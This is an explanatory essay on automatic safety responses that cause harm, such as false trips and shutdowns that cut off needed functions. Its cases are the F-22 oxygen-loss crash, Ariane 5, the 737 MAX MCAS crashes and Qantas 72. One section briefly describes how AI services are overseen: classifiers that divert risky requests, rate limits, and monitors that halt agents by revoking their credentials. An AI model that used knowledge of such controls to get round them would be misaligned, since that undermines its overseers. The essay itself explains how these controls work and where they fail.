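# Automatic protective responses that cause harm: aircraft accidents and the automatic shutdown of AI systems

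## What a protective response is and how it can do harm

A protective response is an automatic action that shuts down, limits, disconnects or takes control of a machine after a sign of danger. On the night of 16 November 2010, an F-22 fighter over Alaska responded to a leak of hot air from its engine ducting by closing the valves that fed the ducts. This also cut off the air supply to the system that made the pilot's oxygen. The aircraft hit the ground 69 seconds after the leak warning, killing the pilot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

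Protective responses have also contributed to accidents in medicine, power grids, cloud computing and driverless cars. Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) already had a chapter titled "Dangerous defences". Such defences now act automatically in more places, including the services through which companies offer AI.

### The parts of a protective response

Every protective response has a trigger, a decision rule and an action. In a household circuit breaker, the trigger is the current flowing through it. The decision rule limits how much current may flow and for how long: a mild overload has to last for minutes before the breaker trips, while a short circuit trips it in a small fraction of a second. The action is to open a pair of contacts, which cuts the power to everything on that circuit.

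Industrial plants use separate hardware for each part. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, calls the pieces the sensor, the logic solver and the final element, and gives the example of a pipeline with a section that can bear only 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure. When at least two read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow alone. Keeping the parts separate helps when reading about an accident, because an action can cut off more than it should even when the sensor read correctly and the rule was sensible.

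A trip is one activation of a protective response. A nuclear reactor, for example, trips when a reading passes its limit and the control rods go into the core. A false trip, which engineers also call a spurious or nuisance trip, happens when the danger the response guards against is absent. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives an example from fire detection. A detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may correctly detect the flame of a welder's torch that threatens nobody. Both produce a false trip. In a missed trip, the danger is present but the response does not act, as when a shutdown valve sticks open while the pressure climbs.

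A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A bench saw is in a safe state when its blade is at rest, but an airliner at cruising height cannot reach one until it lands. Whether a safe state is within reach determines what designers should aim for when something breaks. A fail-safe design goes to a safe state when something breaks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how engineers commonly design process plants so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards shutdown. A fail-operational design keeps working, perhaps less well, because stopping would be dangerous. For example, an airliner with several hydraulic systems can still steer after one of them loses its fluid.

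Some protective actions are milder than a full stop. Throttling slows or limits a system, as when a laptop's processor lowers its speed because it is getting hot. A fallback is a simpler or weaker system that takes over when the main one stops. For example, traffic lights flash amber when their controller has a fault.

### Why engineers count a false trip as safe

Safety engineering has mostly treated missed trips as dangerous and false trips as expensive. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a false trip as a "safe failure" because it puts the equipment in a safe state. That is fair for many machines. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, mainly loses research time when its protection systems act unnecessarily. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses those systems, therefore gives priority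 to preventing dangerous failures and treats needless interventions mainly as reducing availability. It adds that when needless interventions are frequent, they can hide genuine faults.

The label assumes that the state at the end of the trip is safe. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that it normally is, but give two exceptions: an airbag that inflates while the car is moving normally, and a valve that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that separates oil, gas and water on an oil installation. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a workshop report on auditing AI, makes the general point that failure to act is the obvious critical fault in a protection mechanism, but that other faults can also be critical to safety and engineers have to check for them.

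False trips also do harm indirectly. Ye warns that after repeated false trips, operators may lose trust in a protective function and bypass it, temporarily or permanently, so that it doesn't trip when it is needed. Every needless shutdown also requires a restart, and people make mistakes during restarts. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list hazards during restoration and stress on the equipment among the effects. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* identifies more frequent false trips as a possible side effect of fail-safe design. A system designed to shut down when it loses a signal will also shut down when a wire carrying that signal breaks.

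The usual priority still holds, because a plant that tolerates too many missed trips will eventually have the explosion its protection was meant to prevent. But whether a "safe failure" is actually safe depends on the machine and the situation, and someone has to establish that each time.

### Four ways of causing harm

Sometimes a protective response removes a function that people still need. Suppose a faulty kettle trips a household breaker, and a patient's oxygen concentrator is on the same circuit. The breaker has worked as designed, but it has also stopped the concentrator. Engineers can look for this problem in advance because it arises when a needed function relies on the same resource that the protective response cuts off. The F-22's oxygen supply depended in this way on air from the engines.

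In other accidents the response does harm because it acts on a false signal. The same action might have been right if the danger had been real. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) describe automation that does the "right" thing for its own model of the world when the actual world is different. The damage depends largely on how much power the response has. A false signal that lights a warning lamp takes some of the crew's attention, whereas one that moves the control surfaces changes where the aircraft is going. Engineers can make false signals rarer by requiring several sensors to agree or by raising the threshold, at some risk of missing a real danger.

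Even when the signal is correct and the action is well aimed, a protective response can do harm if the system cannot stop safely or if stopping leaves people with a task they cannot do. Perez reports that escalators make ordinary halts with a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually so that riders do not pitch forward; the emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button, takes effect at once and can injure them. A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and an abrupt halt can let them escape. An autopilot that disconnects because its sensors disagree no longer flies on bad data, but the crew must then fly by hand at short notice, possibly with the same bad data on their instruments. Whether that is safe depends on what the crew can manage in the time they have.

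Finally, protective responses can do harm when many of them act together. A generator may disconnect from a power grid to avoid damage when the grid's frequency falls too far. This reduces supply, so the frequency falls further and the next generator reaches its own limit. Each response may be correct for the machine it protects, but together they can black out a region. These are called correlated trips because the responses are triggered by the same disturbance or by each other's effects. Testing one device alone will not reveal the problem. One accident can also combine several of these mechanisms, for instance when a false signal triggers a stop in a place where stopping is dangerous.

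### A test for membership

An accident belongs to this class if there would have been less harm, or none, had the protective response not acted. The response does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one, because accidents usually have several causes.

An ordinary malfunction fails the test. If an engine seizes because a bearing has worn out, no protective response acted, so there is none to take away. A fire that spreads despite the sprinklers also fails, because it would have been worse without them.

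In a missed trip, by contrast, the harm would have been smaller if the protection had acted. Missed trips can be just as deadly as false ones. Perez describes a case involving a manual stop button from February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Anyone who collects cases of harmful stops should also consider cases like this one, because the easiest way to prevent false trips is to make the protection slower to act, which makes missed trips more likely.

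The test excludes some kinds of sabotage but not others. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Disabling protection in this way leads to missed trips, which the test already excludes. But an attacker could instead trigger a working protective response to cause harm through the shutdown. That case would pass the counterfactual question, so the definition must also require that nobody triggered the response in order to do the damage. This condition distinguishes events by their cause more than by the weakness of the design, since an attacker can exploit a shared dependence only if the design has one.

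The test is easiest to apply to a false trip, because there was no danger and the machine would most likely have carried on as before without the response. When the danger was real, the harm that happened must be compared with the harm the danger would have done unchecked, which nobody observed. The F-22's valves closed to prevent a fire. The crash destroyed so much of the aircraft that the U.S. Air Force investigators could not determine what had caused the leak. If the valves had stayed open, the pilot might have flown home with a normal oxygen supply, or the hot air might have set the aircraft on fire.

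A narrower question is often easier to answer, namely whether a different response to the same danger would have done less harm. If a separate oxygen supply had started automatically when the valves closed, the protection against fire would have been the same and the pilot would still have had oxygen. This is a good reason to criticise the design, but it does not show that the aircraft would have been better off with no protection at all.

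A single accident also doesn't show whether a device is worth having. The breaker that stopped the oxygen concentrator may have prevented several house fires, but there would be no accident reports for fires that never started. A collection of accidents can therefore show how protective responses cause harm, but not how often they cause it compared with how often they prevent it.

### Automatic stops in AI deployments

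AI deployments have several kinds of protective response, some in the software and some in the buildings that house it. A safety classifier is a model that scores requests or outputs for danger and can block, divert or halt them. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model as a fallback, as Perez describes. Rate limits, a form of throttling, cap how much a customer can ask of a service in a given time. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as code, accounts and files, and a monitoring program can halt one by revoking its credentials or cutting its connection. A driverless car may brake or pull over automatically when its software cannot continue. In the data centres where the models run, circuit breakers cut off faulty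 equipment, and processors slow down or switch off when they overheat. Decisions by people are not automatic responses, even when they have the same effect on users. For example, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, following a U.S. government order on foreign access. The European Union's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", and Perez objects that the law does not specify what counts as one. It is not obvious what a safe state is for an agent, because a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

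## Protection that shuts off something still needed: the F-22 and Ariane 5

A shared dependence exists when a protective response cuts off a resource, such as electric power, compressed air or a computer's processor, that a needed function relies on. To find one on paper, engineers list everything that draws on the resource. For each item, they ask how long people can do without it and what will replace it. A shared dependence is dangerous only when no replacement starts in time. An oxygen concentrator with a charged battery can safely share a circuit with a faulty kettle, because the battery keeps the oxygen flowing until someone resets the breaker.

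### What bleed air does on an F-22

A jet engine compresses air before burning fuel in it, and ducts carry some of this compressed air, called bleed air, to other equipment. On the F-22 it feeds the environmental control system, which cools the electronics, pressurises the cockpit and supplies the on-board oxygen generator. Gregory Martin, a retired general who chaired an Air Force study of such generators, told Congress that they raise the concentration of oxygen in bleed air and adjust the amount to the cabin pressure and altitude (House Armed Services Committee, *F-22 Pilot Physiological Issues*, 2012). Many fighters have one, partly because it reduces servicing and logistics.

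Compression makes bleed air very hot. If a duct leaks, the air blows onto whatever is next to it and can start a fire, and the engine keeps supplying more until the valves close. Closing them cuts off the heat within seconds, without anyone having to find the leak. That is a reasonable response, and there is a good case for making it automatic in an aircraft with one pilot.

On the F-22 the response closes all the bleed air valves, which then stay closed for the rest of the flight even if the warning clears. Keeping them closed also makes sense, because a duct cools once the hot air stops flowing, so the warning can clear while the duct still has a hole in it. But it meant that the pilot could not restore the oxygen generator. Having two engines did not help either, because the leak was in ducting that both engines fed, and the response shut off the air from both.

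### The crash of 16 November 2010

Captain Jeffrey Haney, an experienced instructor pilot, was rejoining his flight leader after a night training mission over Alaska when the leak began. The Air Force's accident board reconstructed the next 69 seconds largely from a memory unit that survived the crash. The DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of the USAF Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AIB) Report* (2013) reprints the board's account, which gives this sequence:

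| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:42:18 | At 50,870 feet the fire protection system detects a bleed air leak. The caution "C BLEED HOT" appears and the valves begin to close. |
| 19:42:21 | The caution clears, because hot air has stopped flowing. |
| 19:42:23 | A second caution reports that the oxygen generator has failed for lack of air pressure. |
| 19:42:37 | Shortly after this time, air stops reaching the pilot's mask. |
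| 19:42:45 | Haney has cut the engines to idle and begun a controlled descent. At 41,460 feet he stops moving the controls. |
| 19:42:53 | Movements of the stick and pedals start a 240-degree roll that takes the aircraft through inverted flight. |
| 19:43:08 | The movements stop at 24,070 feet. The nose points 44 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft is losing almost 1,000 feet a second. |
| 19:43:24 | At 5,470 feet Haney pulls back hard on the stick. |
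| 19:43:27 | The aircraft hits the ground faster than the speed of sound. |

Haney's first actions followed the checklist, which called for a descent to lower altitude. Breathing air needed a replacement most urgently, because the mask lost its air about 19 seconds after the valves closed. Cabin pressurization and electronics cooling used the same air, but their cautions came on later, after 55 and 60 seconds.

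The ejection seat had a separate oxygen supply, but the pilot had to start it by hand, using a green ring at the rear left edge of the seat. According to the flight manual, the pilot had to pull the ring up out of its slot with about 33 pounds of force, then directly forward with a force that might exceed 40 pounds. The ring moved only about two inches, and the pilot felt no obvious sign that the oxygen had started.

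Haney was wearing bulky winter clothing and night-vision goggles. The board had a pilot try the same task in a cockpit on the ground. The goggles struck the canopy, so the pilot had to brace himself and shift his body to see the ring, and he accidentally moved the stick and pedals as he did. The board inferred that Haney had started the roll in the same way. It also found that the ring could drop between the seat and the console after a failed pull and be hard to retrieve. Haney had recently reviewed the procedure for this malfunction, but the training did not reproduce the experience of being unable to breathe.

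### The dispute over the cause

The board's president, Brigadier General James Browne, found "by clear and convincing evidence" that the cause was Haney's failure to recognise the dive and recover in time. Browne attributed that failure to Haney fixing his attention on one problem, no longer scanning his instruments and the view outside, and having unrecognised spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position and motion. He listed the training gap, the winter equipment, the oxygen control and the unintended stick movements as contributing factors. The board included the automatic shutoff in its chain of events but did not list it as a cause or contributing factor.

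The Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined whether the report supported this opinion to the standard that Air Force rules require, and concluded that it did not. Its five findings vary in weight:

- The three reasons conflict. A pilot who is looking neither at his instruments nor at the horizon is not misreading them.
- The board had too little evidence that Haney's mask was sealed to his face. Investigators recovered only the right-hand fastening on the helmet, so he might have released the left side to breathe cockpit air.
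- The board dismissed sudden incapacitation, the effects of acceleration and lack of oxygen without adequate analysis.
- The report lacked detail in several places. It stated, for example, that Haney had not activated the emergency oxygen, but did not explain how the analysis had reached that result. The laboratory had written only "most likely".
- Of the 109 references in the summary of facts, 60 were incorrect or did not lead to the information cited.

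The third finding matters most for the cause of the crash. According to the board, Haney made no deliberate control movement for 39 seconds. The Inspector General's team watched a qualified F-22 pilot handle a similar emergency in a simulator. In steep attitudes, that pilot checked the instruments or the horizon at least once every seven seconds, and let go of the oxygen ring as soon as a new warning sounded. Haney did not appear to react to two such warnings. A single pilot in a simulator is a weak comparison for someone who cannot breathe in a real aircraft, but the contrast leaves open whether lack of oxygen had impaired Haney. The Inspector General added that Haney would probably have noticed the loss of oxygen only when he tried to inhale, with his lungs nearly empty, and cited research suggesting that thinking can deteriorate in under a minute in that condition.

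The Air Force conceded that the report could have been clearer and agreed to correct references and expand some of the analysis, but it stood by Browne's opinion. A task force argued that lack of oxygen could not have incapacitated Haney whether his mask was on or off. With the mask off, he would have been breathing cockpit air at an equivalent altitude of no more than 20,000 feet and could have functioned for about 17 minutes. With it on, he had been breathing 90 to 94 per cent oxygen until the supply stopped, and could have held his breath for longer than the 69 seconds. The Air Force also pointed to his attempt to pull out of the dive, which shows that he was conscious at the end but not whether he was impaired earlier.

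The DoD Inspector General was not persuaded, partly because the task force had relied on analysis from outside the board's report. In an item-by-item reply, the Air Force rejected only 14 of the criticisms of the board's references, and 12 of those concerned an animation that the board had cited in place of the underlying data. The Inspector General's assessment weakens the case against the pilot but does not propose another cause.

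According to the board, Haney lost track of the aircraft because he was trying to restore his oxygen. The main alternative is that the loss of oxygen impaired him. Both explanations start with the closing of the valves, so the dispute matters less to a study of the shutoff than it first appears. It is well established that the leak warning led the valves to close, which stopped all air to the oxygen generator, that the system worked as designed, and that no other supply started automatically.

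The leak remains unexplained. Mechanics had disconnected and reconnected the bleed air ducts a week earlier, while replacing both engines, but inspectors found no defects. Air Force reviewers had doubts about exactly when the pilot's breathing became restricted. Nobody knows whether the mask stayed sealed, what Haney was looking at during the dive, or whether a fire would have followed if the valves had stayed open.

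### Fifteen pounds of standby oxygen

The F-22's original design included a standby oxygen supply, which engineers removed in 1992 to save about 15 pounds. The designers considered the hand-operated emergency system an adequate backup and thought the oxygen generator unlikely to fail, according to the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Aircraft Oxygen Generation* (2012), quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Breathing Free?* (2015). In service, the generator shut down more often than they had expected. Among aircraft with on-board oxygen generators, only the F-22 had neither a backup supply nor a reservoir to provide breathable air if the pilot could not start the emergency system.

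According to FlightGlobal, Martin said of the removal, "In retrospect, that was not an appropriate decision." Most older fighters also required the pilot to start emergency oxygen by hand, so the decision was less reckless than it may now seem. Haney's family sued the main contractors in 2011, alleging that the backup system was defective because it did not start automatically. The contractors settled for an undisclosed amount.

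The Scientific Advisory Board made an automatic backup oxygen supply its top priority, and in May 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave the Air Force 180 days to develop and install one. The first system flew on a test aircraft after 179 days, and by April 2015 every F-22 had one. It supplies pure oxygen automatically if the cabin rapidly loses pressure or the environmental control system shuts down, and the pilot can also start it from a panel within reach. The Air Force also ordered new handles for the older emergency system to make them easier to reach and grip in winter gear. The valves can still close when there is a hot leak, so the aircraft is as well protected against fire as before.

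This work also responded to a wider problem. From 2008, F-22 pilots reported episodes resembling oxygen shortage, and in 2011 the Air Force grounded the fleet for four months. Investigators attributed the episodes mainly to restricted breathing, caused in part by a pressure vest that inflated when it should not have, and to high concentrations of oxygen at low altitude. They did not name the leak protection as a cause. Clinton Cragg, who led an independent NASA review, told the House Armed Services Committee that people often treated the systems supplying the pilot's air as separate, although the episodes came from interactions between them. Checking the fire protection and the oxygen generator separately can likewise confirm that the valves close correctly and that the generator works when it has air, but miss that closing the valves cuts off that air.

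### The F-22 crash at Nellis in 2004

An earlier F-22 crash seems similar at first, because the loss of a supply also disabled something vital. On 20 December 2004, an F/A-22, as the Air Force then called the aircraft, became uncontrollable as it took off from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot ejected and had only minor injuries.

The executive summary of the US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation, F/A-22 S/N 00-4014* traces the crash to a routine engine shutdown on the ground. The pilot had started the engines and run a successful built-in test of the flight controls, then shut the engines down so mechanics could service another system. A small auxiliary engine was still running, and the pilot believed it kept the flight controls powered throughout, as did most of the F/A-22 staff the investigators interviewed. But the power dropped out for less than a second, according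 to Air Combat Command's *F/A-22 accident report released*. This disabled all three of the sensor units that measure the aircraft's rotation, and an F-22 cannot fly without them.

Trimble, who covered the board's findings for *Flight International*, explains that because of the manufacturer's programming, the sensor units could register a momentary loss of power as a command to enter test mode, which froze them. The defect was already known, and about 20 units had gone back to the manufacturer for suspected freezing. In those cases, only one or two units had frozen at a time, and a cockpit warning light had come on. The aircraft had no way to warn the pilot when all three failed. A second built-in test would have revealed the fault, but ambiguous technical orders had led the pilot to think it unnecessary.

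None of these accounts of the Nellis crash involves a protective response. The pilot shut the engines down for maintenance, which caused the power gap, and the units went into test mode by mistake. No sign of danger triggered any of these steps, so the crash doesn't count as a case of harmful protection. It was a malfunction, made worse by a missing warning. But it does show that three copies of a device give little protection against a fault that all three share. That weakness also destroyed the first Ariane 5, in which a protective response was involved.

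### Ariane 5 and the rule that stopped both units

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference units. Each used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to track which way the rocket was pointing. The units had identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main flight computer while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

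The trouble began in a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number. It then converted the value to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. On this flight the value was too large, and the conversion produced an error.

The routine served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight. Running it that long let the launch team resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. This had proved useful once, in 1989. The value stayed within the limit on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

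The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about the one related to horizontal velocity.

The conversion error led to the rocket's destruction by triggering a protective response. The unit's specification required it to report a failure, store the details in memory and shut down its processor after any error of this type. The standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds after the ignition command for the main engine, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped. The computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the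 engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore its boosters away.

Their separation triggered another protective response, the self-destruct system. This one worked properly and blew up the rocket, which was already disintegrating only a kilometre from the launch pad.

The alignment routine had no use in flight, but it ran on the same processor as the essential calculation of the rocket's attitude. When the routine failed, the rule stopped everything on that processor. A restart could not help, because the unit could not easily work out the rocket's attitude again after a shutdown.

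### Why a second unit did not help

The shutdown rule suited the kind of failure that its designers had in mind. Suppose that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random hardware fault during a launch. If the faults are independent, the chance that both units fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Under those conditions, it makes sense to stop a suspect unit at once. This keeps bad data away from the main computer and does little harm, because the other unit is almost certainly healthy.

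This multiplication no longer applies when both units have the same design fault. The two units ran the same software during the same flight, so the conditions that caused the error in one also caused it in the other. If those conditions arise with probability *q*, the chance of losing both units to the fault is roughly *q*, and a third identical unit would not reduce it. Ariane 5's normal flight path produced those conditions, so *q* was close to 1. The two shutdowns were a small example of correlated trips, which can involve far more machines on a power grid.

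The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Engineers had assumed software was correct until it was shown to be faulty. The board thought they should instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

Ariane 5 meets the test for membership more clearly than the F-22 does. The shutdowns were meant to guard against hardware faults, but the hardware in both units was healthy, so in that respect they were false trips. The board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. That judgement is well founded because the value that caused the error was of no use after lift-off, although nobody can observe the flight that would have followed.

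Several of the board's recommendations would have prevented the loss of flight 501. One was to switch off the alignment routine at lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed in flight. Another was to confine errors, where feasible, to the task in which they occur, which would have stopped the alignment but left the attitude calculation running.

The board also recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best-effort data, which carries more risk. A unit with a genuine hardware fault may send a wrong value that looks plausible, and shutting it off and switching to a healthy standby would then be safer. Flight 501 shows what can happen when a computer steers by meaningless numbers. Best-effort data is useful only if the computer receiving it can judge how far to trust it.

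According to the board, engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's expected flight. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the requirements gave the supplier no reason to run that test. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a case study in system engineering, and the testing history supports that approach. The project simulated many complete flights, including equipment failures and recovery from them. In 1992, however, it had decided to use software models in place of the real inertial units, partly because it considered the units fully qualified on their own. The simulations therefore could not reveal an error that existed only in the real units' software.

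## Protection that acts on a false signal: the 737 MAX, Qantas 72 and the choice of threshold

Ariane 5's main computer steered by false data, and a protective response can go wrong in the same way when a sensor reports a danger that does not exist. In aviation the reading is often the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. Airliners measure the angle with small vanes on the sides of the fuselage, and a broken or badly calibrated vane can signal a stall in normal flight.

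### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

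MCAS is a borderline case of a protective response because Boeing added it to improve handling. It belongs here because a reading that normally means an approaching stall triggered an automatic action that took some control away from the pilots.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, explains how one bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS. The aircraft had two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side.

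Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but using the switches also reset it. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA explains that each new command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its position. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to balance each time. If a pilot trimmed only part of the way back, the next command began with the stabiliser already partly nose-down, and after several rounds the pilot could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

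On other 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing designed the MAX to disable this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling the column back. The crew could still cut power to the stabiliser motor with switches beside the thrust levers.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, after repeated instrument faults, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed at their destination. They reported several faults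 but did not mention the stick shaker or switching off the motor.

The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. The KNKT timeline gives the stabiliser's position in units, where zero is fully nose-down. The stabiliser was at 6.6 units before take-off.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | The captain's stick shaker starts as the nose wheel lifts. |
| 06:22:33 | The flaps finish retracting. Automatic trim pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The crew extends the flaps again. |
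| 06:25:27 | The flaps are up again and MCAS activates. The captain trims back to 6.19 units. |
| 06:25:40 to 06:30:42 | MCAS activates 20 more times. The captain trims back after each one, and the stabiliser is at 4.8 units at the end. |
| 06:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over. |
| 06:31:00 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds and moves the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer trims back for one second. |
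| 06:31:27 | Another 8-second activation brings it to 1.3 units. The first officer is pulling with a force of 82 pounds. |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS activates for 4 seconds, leaving 0.3 units. The pull reaches 93 pounds. |
| 06:31:54 | The flight recorder stops. |

For five minutes the captain held the aircraft roughly level by reversing each automatic nose-down command. The first officer then took over and mostly used the trim switches for a second or two at a time, and within a minute the stabiliser had moved almost to its nose-down limit. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

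Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. An alert should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which only about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing had found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. The alert might have made little difference in flight, since its procedure required no action by the crew, but it would have pointed the mechanics in Jakarta to the sensor.

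Boeing's safety analysis had also followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer. KNKT concluded that the assumption was wrong given the repeated activations. It listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

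The day before flight 610, the same aircraft flew from Denpasar with the same faulty sensor and false stall warning, but with the stabiliser motor off, and it reached its destination. A different crew was flying, so the comparison is not perfect, but it is strong evidence that flight 610 would have survived without MCAS.

### Ethiopian 302 and the dispute about the crew

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. An angle-of-attack sensor had failed immediately after take-off and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down, according to Ethiopia's transport minister in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737 8*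 (2022).

Two unrelated physical faults had now caused the same sequence within five months. In the second case, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence for this.

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's investigators, who gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS based on erroneous sensor data. The NTSB agreed that MCAS contributed to the crash, but argued that the crew's handling of the aircraft and the airline's inadequate preparation also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before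 the crash.

Both accounts are compatible with calling this a harmful protective response, since any mishandling by the crew came after MCAS had activated. The NTSB's argument matters more for the choice of remedy, because better training would help a good deal if poor handling was a large part of the cause. But regulators had already tried a revised procedure, and a second aircraft crashed after that. The FAA decided that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

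### What Boeing changed

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with changes to all three parts of the response. The trigger now uses both sensors, and MCAS does not activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The decision rule allows one activation each time the angle of attack becomes high, and resets only after the reading has returned to a low value. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. The action is limited so that, however far MCAS moves the stabiliser, the pilots can still control the nose by pulling on the column.

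The first change alone would have kept MCAS off on the Lion Air flight, because the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees, far more than the 5.5-degree threshold. The other two changes help if both sensors are wrong together. MCAS would still push the nose down in error, but only once, and the pilots could overcome it.

MCAS is now unavailable whenever the sensors disagree, even if the angle of attack really is high. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes that pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If MCAS doesn't activate when it should, the control column feels lighter in a part of flight that airliners rarely enter, which is a small drawback compared with the danger of a false activation.

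### Qantas 72

An Airbus A330 has three air data units that independently supply the angle of attack and other measurements to the flight control computers. These computers guard against a stall by lowering the nose. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when one of its units began sending bursts of wrong values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how some of these values got past a filter designed to stop them.

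When all three units agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for an isolated spike, which ended before the computers returned to live data. But the faulty unit sent many spikes, and some were 1.2 seconds apart. A second spike could arrive just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers would accept it as genuine.

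Two minutes after the fault began, the aircraft pitched abruptly to 8.4 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It dropped 690 feet before returning to its previous altitude, and the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

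The other two units worked normally throughout, so the aircraft had enough information to reject the false reading, but the rule for combining the readings was weak. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s did not reveal this weakness, partly because nobody had fully considered a unit that produced frequent spikes. The unit also labelled its wrong air data as valid. It had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, but investigators never found out what triggered this.

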